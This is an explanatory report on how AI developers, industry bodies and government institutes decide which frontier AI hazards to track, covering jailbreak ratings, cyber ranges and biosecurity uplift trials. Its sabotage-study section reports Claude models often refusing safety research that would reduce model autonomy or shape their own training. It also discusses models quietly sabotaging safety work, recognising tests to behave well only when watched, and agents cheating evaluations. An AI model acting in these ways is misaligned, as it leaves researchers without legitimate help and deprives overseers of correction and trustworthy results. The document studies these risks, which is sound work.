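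The Forum's cyber work also includes a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026) reported on the scale in November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum does not yet know whether different assessors reach similar scores. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

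### What members tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share sensitive information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, it covers three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm, with CBRN, offensive cyber and model autonomy as examples

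The last kind is the most relevant to risk lists. If one company discovers that its model can do something unexpectedly dangerous, its competitors can test for the same ability before they release their own models.

A year on, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for biological and cyber prompts that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The update gave no example of a warning that led a member to track a new hazard, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because such a warning might well be too sensitive to publish.

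The agreement does not replace reporting to the authorities. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argued that these are separate tools and that confusing them produces mechanisms too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. Companies also face legal limits on what they can tell competitors. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026) asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows.

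### Should the industry define its own duties?

A common definition has advantages. Outside testers could compare two companies' models if both companies meant the same thing by uplift, and members could more easily use each other's warnings. A common definition could also protect the stricter companies from their competitors. The Forum notes that Google's framework makes adoption of some protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also allow themselves to reconsider some safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable protection. If all the members tracked the same hazards at the same thresholds, they would have less reason to invoke these clauses. The companies also know more than most outsiders about what unreleased models can do.

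The main objection is that the companies are setting the limits of their own obligations. The organisations that would have to address any added category also choose the Forum's board and fund it. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds companies' frameworks into its reporting requirements. If a law starts from a company's list of hazards, a hazard that the industry has left out may be missing from public reports as well.

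The Forum accepts part of this objection. At the end of its June report, it says that deciding how much risk is acceptable, and how to weigh that risk against the benefits of AI, "requires inclusive public discourse, diverse stakeholder input, and appropriate governance structures". But this passage is about how much of a listed risk society should tolerate. The Forum does not ask the public which hazards belong on the list, and by that point it has already used its four features to exclude many candidates. The Seoul commitments made the same distinction. The report does invite researchers and organisations to email feedback, but it does not promise to publish it or respond.

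Shared tests would keep their advantages even if industry didn't control the list of hazards. Members could agree on one measure of biological uplift while a more independent body examined proposals for new categories. Recent plans go only part of the way toward this arrangement. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that three Forum members want to launch a self-regulatory body by early 2027, modelled on the one for American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight of the body, but reportedly went ahead without it after a draft executive order stalled.

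A more open process began in 2026 at INCITS, an American standards organisation, which is developing a formal standard for managing frontier risks. Meserole supports the project, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites participants from outside the companies. The standard's working title refers to "unique risks from frontier AI", so those participants will have to decide early which risks count as unique. If they adopt the Forum's four features, the standard will also omit most of the hazards that the Forum's members leave out today.

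## Joint testing with the UK and US government institutes

The Frontier Model Forum's threat models come from the companies and the specialists they invite. Unlike the Forum, government testers have colleagues in intelligence and weapons agencies who know what attackers are trying to do. But neither Britain nor the United States has given its testing institute a general power to examine models before release, so both institutes depend on developers for access.

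The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation in the British technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two governments announced them in 2023 as AI Safety Institutes. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reported in September 2026 that the president had officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did most of the work described here under the older name.

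### How the institutes get access

The American institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluations before a model's public release, assessments afterward, and other research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

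For these tests, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it would reveal little about what it could do without those refusals. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. The developer decides what to do about the results, because CAISI cannot block a release.

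UK AISI's access depends on promises that leading developers made around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and on later memoranda with individual companies.

Politicians set broad limits on what a test covers. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the results "updated MOUs". The institutes design their own tests within those limits, but the developer controls which version of the model they see and how much of its reasoning they see.

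That last point can limit what the testers find. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had access to the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models, but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, for the sabotage study they report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Yet OpenAI had given several other outside organisations direct access to GPT-5's reasoning, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI also reserves the right to approve what private testers publish, but the same terms may not apply to the two government institutes, because it lists its work with them separately.

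### The first joint tests

The two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. They published a second, of OpenAI's o1, in December. Both models are long obsolete, but the evaluations show how the institutes chose what to test when the arrangement was new.

The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks to get past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. The clearest result for o1 was in cyber, where it solved 45% of the American institute's challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. The best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. In biology and software development, o1 did about as well as the earlier models. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

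The table sets the subjects of the two joint reports beside the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had in force.

| Subject | Sonnet test | o1 test | Anthropic's framework, October 2024 | OpenAI's framework, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes | Yes | Listed, within CBRN | Listed, within CBRN |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Under investigation, no threshold | Listed |
| Software and AI development | Yes | Yes | AI research listed | AI research listed, within model autonomy |
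| Chemical, radiological and nuclear | No | No | Listed, within CBRN | Listed, within CBRN |
| Persuasion | No | No | Not listed | Listed |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | No | A protection, not a hazard | A protection, not a hazard |

The institutes tested fewer hazards than OpenAI listed, and they tested only capabilities that the developer already listed or was studying. UK AISI researches persuasion, but these tests did not cover it.

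Cyber at Anthropic is the only case in the table where a joint test covered a hazard before the developer listed it. Anthropic had listed advanced cyber threats by February 2026. The joint test may have contributed, but the timing is weak evidence of influence because Anthropic was already studying the subject, OpenAI had listed it since 2023, and the models were getting much better at hacking.

### New names and new priorities

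The British government renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. A new team, run with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Research on whether humans can keep control of AI systems continued, as the sabotage study shows.

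The American change came in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, MeriTalk reported. The new centre would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop standards from limiting innovators.

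The word "demonstrable" favours hazards with existing tests and known attackers. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate because much of the concern is about systems that don't exist yet. But "such as" leaves some room for other hazards, and the centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes work that developers' frameworks mostly leave out: backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, foreign influence through those systems, and the state of international competition. The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

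Developers' lists changed in 2025, but the institutes' new priorities don't explain most of the changes. OpenAI shortened its tracked list that April, and the misuse hazards left on it were the same three that Lutnick named almost two months later. OpenAI may have anticipated the change in Washington, or Lutnick's department may have borrowed the industry's categories. The match could also have a common cause, since these are the hazards that both sides had tests for.

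Google DeepMind moved in the other direction that September, when it added harmful manipulation to the hazards it tracks. Britain's new interest in fraud and child sexual abuse had no obvious effect either. Most developers still handle both crimes through ordinary product rules.

### A test that supported OpenAI's cyber rating

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The results also fit the Critical rating that OpenAI had already given Astra.

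Many cyber evaluations use "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver looks for a hidden string in deliberately vulnerable software. Ghanem (2025) argued in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represent defenders badly. UK AISI therefore used its risk modelling to guide the design of networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these networks, which simulated a small and weakly defended company. GPT-5.5 was the second, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported.

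The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path in a network whose security design had already passed review, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

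GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But UK AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. A member of the public using the released model against a company with active defenders would face a much harder task.

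OpenAI had announced its rating of Astra three months earlier, on 1 September, so this report cannot have caused it. The institute may have shared earlier findings privately, but OpenAI's announcement describes the company's own benchmarks and expert-led assessments and doesn't mention any government tester.

Even so, UK AISI's test gave OpenAI's rating a second and largely independent basis, in a category that OpenAI has tracked since 2023. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack from beginning to end against a hardened target, given only a general goal. The evidence that OpenAI published in September mostly concerned the first condition, and included attacks on a browser and an operating system and benchmarks of exploit development. Zero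 Energy comes closer to testing the second, although a network without active defenders is only a partial stand-in for a hardened target.

Both sides now need harder tests, because a test that a model passes every time can't show how much better the next model is. Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, and Zero Energy has the same problem with its top result. OpenAI built a newer version of ExploitBench, partly because it worried that Astra had seen the answers in training.

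### A test for sabotage

UK AISI's study of sabotage, by contrast, concerns a hazard for which few developers set a separate threshold. An AI model that a company uses as a research assistant might quietly do bad work on safety projects, such as writing poor training data or choosing a monitor that misses the behaviour researchers want to catch. Later models could then be more dangerous without anyone knowing why. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a research category called undermining safeguards.

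Souly and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. They used Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic in which one model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. They adapted it to look like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in use inside Anthropic.

Each scenario combined four choices:

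- the purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, or simply improving its mathematics
- the activity, such as producing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user

The researchers varied these one at a time to see what affected a model's behaviour. An automated grader flagged possible sabotage, and people then checked a sample of the flagged conversations.

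The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, and every suspected case they checked by hand was a false alarm. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher knows about it, but it could still slow safety work.

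A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. To measure how recognisable their simulations were, the researchers compared them with real records of the institute's own use of Claude Code. On ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell the two apart, and the best model was 62% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. The pre-release Opus 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

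Souly and colleagues call their results "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage. A model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or only after a trigger that the scenarios did not include. They also did not test other ways a misaligned model could cause harm.

The study is evidence that an institute with negotiated access can study hazards that lack established thresholds. It also shows how much a government tester can depend on one company, since Anthropic supplied the unreleased model and made the testing tool, the model that ran the tests, and Claude Code, the product being imitated. The researchers had to work out how Claude Code operates by inspecting the requests it sends. They cite earlier work on this threat model, so they did not originate it. They contributed a more realistic way to measure it, which could eventually help it meet OpenAI's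 requirement that a tracked hazard be measurable.

### A hazard that needs classified knowledge

Nuclear weapons are the best case for the view that governments know things companies can't find out. A developer can't reliably tell which answers would help a weapons programme without already knowing the correct ones, and American law keeps much of that information secret, no matter who produces it.

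In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a top-secret environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its engineers could read without seeing the underlying secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. By then it had started running the classifier on real conversations and planned to share the approach with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum.

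Here the government clearly supplied knowledge and the company used it. The partnership changed a safeguard and presumably refined the threat model behind it. But it did not add nuclear weapons to Anthropic's list, because the company's first framework, from September 2023, already covered all four CBRN threats.

OpenAI faced the same secrecy and gave it as a reason to stop tracking nuclear risk. Anthropic's experience weakens that argument by showing that an agency can turn secret information into a tool a company can use. But it doesn't refute the argument, because a company with a classifier that detects suspicious conversations still may not know how much a model would help a weapons programme. Anthropic's experience also doesn't affect OpenAI's other reason, which is that fissile material is hard to get.

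### When an agency sets the threshold

In all of these cases, the developer still decided which hazards to list and what level of danger was unacceptable. In June 2026, the US government claimed part of the decision about unacceptable danger. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects sensitive government networks, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

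A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Under the order, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or clearance.

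The threshold is quite different from those in companies' frameworks. It determines which models the government wants to see early and doesn't by itself require any safeguard. It also covers only cyber, so under the text of the order, a model that was extremely dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. Because the measurements are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's threshold is above or below OpenAI's High or Critical levels.

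The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it significant that an intelligence agency will lead the evaluation of commercial AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, CAISI keeps a role, and its existing tests may feed into the new process. CAISI's current mandate is to lead the unclassified evaluations, still focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. In August, an NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

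Officials finished the detailed framework for the programme in August, and the companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the public cannot see which models the framework includes, its thresholds or its trusted partners. Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open models. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could matter a great deal to UK AISI, whose December report shows that it can still test American models, though not necessarily before their release.

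Events in June cast doubt on whether the framework is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos and Fable 5 models over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement, according to Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). Meanwhile, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That seems about right for closed models with strong cyber capabilities, because a company that has seen a competitor's models taken down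 for 18 days has good reason to cooperate.

### Do the institutes confirm the lists or add to them?

On one reading, the institutes mostly confirm categories that developers already have, because a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has reason to stay close to the company's own concerns. The joint tests of 2024 and Zero Energy fit this reading. Another reading is that governments supply threat knowledge that companies lack. The nuclear partnership fits this second reading, as does the National Cyber Security Centre's help with the cyber ranges, though less directly.

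The first reading describes the effect on the lists well, but negotiated access is probably not the main cause. CAISI also tests Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and needs no permission to do so. If access were the main constraint, these tests should cover many hazards that American developers leave out. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did go beyond the usual subjects by checking how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but that subject came from CAISI's political mandate. The mandate also lists cyber, biological and chemical risks as priorities, and no developer had to negotiate for their inclusion.

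Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues for the second reading. In her view, knowledge of how hostile groups and states try to acquire dangerous capabilities remains behind "highly classified walls". In cyber, companies and officials at least have established ways to exchange unclassified information, but she sees no equivalent for biology, where attacks are rare and there is little public evidence. She proposes a permanent centre where government and industry could combine what they know.

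Such a centre would probably make existing categories more accurate before adding new ones. Intelligence agencies know most about weapons and hacking, which developers already list, and have no special knowledge of chatbots' effects on mental health or of discrimination in hiring. Secrecy may hide how much officials have already changed a threshold or a test, but it would not hide a new category, because the developer would have to name it in its published framework. OpenAI would have to do this, for example, if a classified briefing persuaded it to track nuclear risk again.

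## Biosecurity specialists and developers' biological threat models

Developers can learn how biological attacks work without a classified briefing by hiring consultants and scientists who have spent their careers on the subject, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since 2023. An AI company's own staff rarely includes people who know why weapons programmes succeed or fail. A microbiologist on staff can check whether a model's answer is correct, but it takes different experience to know which answers an attacker would need and at which steps earlier attackers failed despite having those answers.

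Some of that experience is restricted, and even the specialists have few past cases to study. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, note that, to their knowledge, nobody who develops these tests has planned or carried out a biological attack. They have to reason from past cases, and a determined attacker might find a route that none of them considered.

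### Who does the work and who pays for it

Gryphon Scientific, an American biosafety and biodefence consultancy, was among the first to work for AI developers. Anthropic hired it in 2023 to look for dangerous biological knowledge in Claude. Gryphon also designed the tasks for an OpenAI experiment published in January 2024. The tasks followed the five stages, from ideation to release, that OpenAI still uses in its tests, so Gryphon plausibly shaped part of OpenAI's biological threat model. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024 and has continued to assess models for developers.

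RAND, a non-profit research institute with many government clients, ran its own early experiment on whether chatbots help people plan an attack. SecureBio writes tests and applies them to unreleased models, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, after an earlier contract with CAISI. For the European work, it belongs to a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Other members include SaferAI, the policy institute GovAI, and Nemesys Insights, where Ackerman works.

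Biosecurity is a small field, and the overlap among the specialists who advise developers and regulators probably makes threat models more alike. If a company and its regulator get their tests from the same few specialists, both will look for the same dangers.

### From quizzes to the laboratory

The first tests were quizzes, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. A developer can easily run a quiz on every new model, but the score is hard to interpret. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that gets three quarters of the questions wrong but whose correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one part of an attack, so that the low score would hide the danger. They also object that existing benchmarks don't distinguish a state laboratory from a small cell of extremists,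 and leave out work that isn't biological, such as choosing a target. Their own scheme, which so far covers only bacterial threats, derives its questions from the tasks an attacker would face.

Other studies tested whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. In RAND's experiment, small teams playing attackers planned an attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI gave Gryphon's tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of the participants could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Average accuracy with GPT-4 was higher by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both experiments tested planning on paper, with models that are now obsolete.

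#### Troubleshooting

SecureBio and its partners designed the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, to measure practical skill. Its questions are about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, problems a beginner would take to a supervisor. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers one developer's results on it.

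Experts scored about 22% overall on the test and 21.1% on the questions without images. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities, according to a post by a METR researcher (METR, 2026). The experts' scores are low partly because each question offers between four and ten statements, and a test-taker who misses one of the correct ones gets no credit. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues. The result therefore compares o3 with specialists working alone and in a hurry, and does not show whether a beginner could use the model's advice.

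*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with computer-based biology problems. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, recruited 57 novices for eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several AI models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

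On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. Almost 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. There are two reasons for caution. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice tests. On a long virology design task, where the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, the group with AI did no better than the group without it, so the models may have helped mostly by finding information.

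#### Trials at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested practical skill rather than knowledge. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with only the internet. The group was too small for a statistically significant result, but watching the participants helped the researchers see where controls might limit misuse.

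Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

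The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was far from statistically significant. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored.

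So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a substantial benefit.

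The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, helped pay for the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The trial was also pre-registered, which would have made it hard to change the main measure in response to a result the industry disliked.

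### Novices, experts and the decisions of 2025

In a 2023 paper, biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two ways a model could add to biological danger. It could enable people to make a known weapon they could not have made before, or it could help people who already have the skills to make something worse than anything known. He expected language models mainly to widen access and specialised biological tools mainly to raise the possible harm.

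Developers' thresholds now draw much the same distinction. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices and known threats. A model reaches the higher Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work itself without human intervention. In the framework Anthropic used in 2025, the threshold above the one for non-experts concerned state programmes with expert teams. Neither company is known to credit Sandbrink for this distinction, and biodefence specialists have long sorted attackers by skill. The field as a whole probably influenced both frameworks, but there isn't enough evidence to attribute that influence to one person.

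The tests a developer needs depend on whether it is concerned about low-skill attackers or state programmes. Ackerman and colleagues argue that low-skill attackers deserve more attention than they get, because they are more likely to attempt an attack and gain more from a model's help. State programmes start with far more knowledge, so a test of basic advice would show little about how much a model helps them.

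In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which it had never used before. The company could no longer rule out that the model crossed the lower threshold, though it had not established that it did. Part of the evidence was an uplift trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result contributed to the decision, although earlier trials of this sort had very few participants, often eight to ten.

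OpenAI took a similar step that July when it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

These decisions are good evidence of outside influence on safeguards. Contractors had written or graded some of the tests, and the results directly informed what the companies did. The specialists also changed which kinds of evidence counted. As the METR post explains, companies used to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. That argument stopped working once the models outperformed the experts.

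Participants in the Active Site trial used Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's best models of that summer, with the safety classifiers off, and still did not finish significantly more often. If the trial had come first, both companies would have had a reason to wait, but it would not have ruled out the danger, because the estimate allowed for a large effect. The METR post also argues that safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waits for a positive trial will start too late. That seems right for safeguards that can be relaxed later, although researchers are hindered when a model refuses legitimate questions about biology.

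### Hazards that scientists have proposed

Gryphon's specialists more likely confirmed the biological hazard and made it concrete for Anthropic than brought it to the company's attention, because Anthropic commissioned their work when it already suspected a problem. Biology is still the best candidate for a hazard that specialists added to a developer's list. Gryphon was examining Claude in the first half of 2023, and Anthropic's first framework, which covered biological weapons, followed in September.

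Mirror life is a clearer test because the warning came from scientists outside the AI industry. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, but known organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for RAND, Glickstein (2026) notes that mirror life does not exist yet but that scientists might be able to develop it in the next ten to 30 years.

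OpenAI does not list mirror life among its tracked or research categories. It doesn't need to, because a model that helped experts create a mirror organism would presumably meet the Critical threshold for biology. The threat models behind that threshold are mostly private, so readers can't tell from the published categories whether a developer considers mirror life when it designs its tests. Direct testing would be hard because nobody has made a mirror organism, which means there are no experienced practitioners to compare a model with.

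Viruses designed with AI are a more immediate concern. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues that scientists have now shown that AI can help produce new viruses, and that governments should build several layers of defence before the danger becomes undeniable. OpenAI has begun to test for a related risk by inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without its usual restrictions, would suggest new biological threats in response to open-ended prompts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel scenarios.

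Another outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the same model could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result on that test. In both cases, outsiders clarified the part of the biological category that concerns experts and new agents, where earlier tests were weakest.

Frontier developers often don't make specialised biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as protein sequences. Universities and small companies produce many of them. A developer's safety framework covers only its own models, so it doesn't address dangerous tools made by others. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that European law should require the company behind ESM3, a model for designing proteins, to assess and reduce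 the model's risks. Tech Policy Press reports that the EU's guidance may leave many of these models uncovered.

Frontier developers can't ignore the tools altogether. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that a general AI agent may be able to operate them. An agent may also be able to rebuild them. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test that the British institute developed with SecureBio to measure this ability. If agents become good at rebuilding the tools, a hazard that other companies are now responsible for will return to frontier developers' lists, again within the existing category.

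### Do the tests measure real risk?

The oldest objection is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. On this view, a chatbot that passes a virology exam can give a novice good instructions but not the skill to carry them out. The Active Site trial gives the objection some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell between the second and eighth weeks.

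Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term covers very different skills. People can learn routine laboratory technique in weeks, as many thousands of students do, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but don't think misuse always requires it.

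*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another reply, based on the trial's own records. It reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of one of the core tasks. In the original count, 56 participants with AI had requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most failed for lack of manual skill. But many had also requested wrong materials, and when the researchers read the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice about a step that needed no manual skill.

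Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable but untested. The researchers acknowledge that some of the people who chose wrongly would also have failed at the bench, so 41% is an upper bound. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring, because improvements in models remove the barrier of bad advice but not that of poor lab skills.

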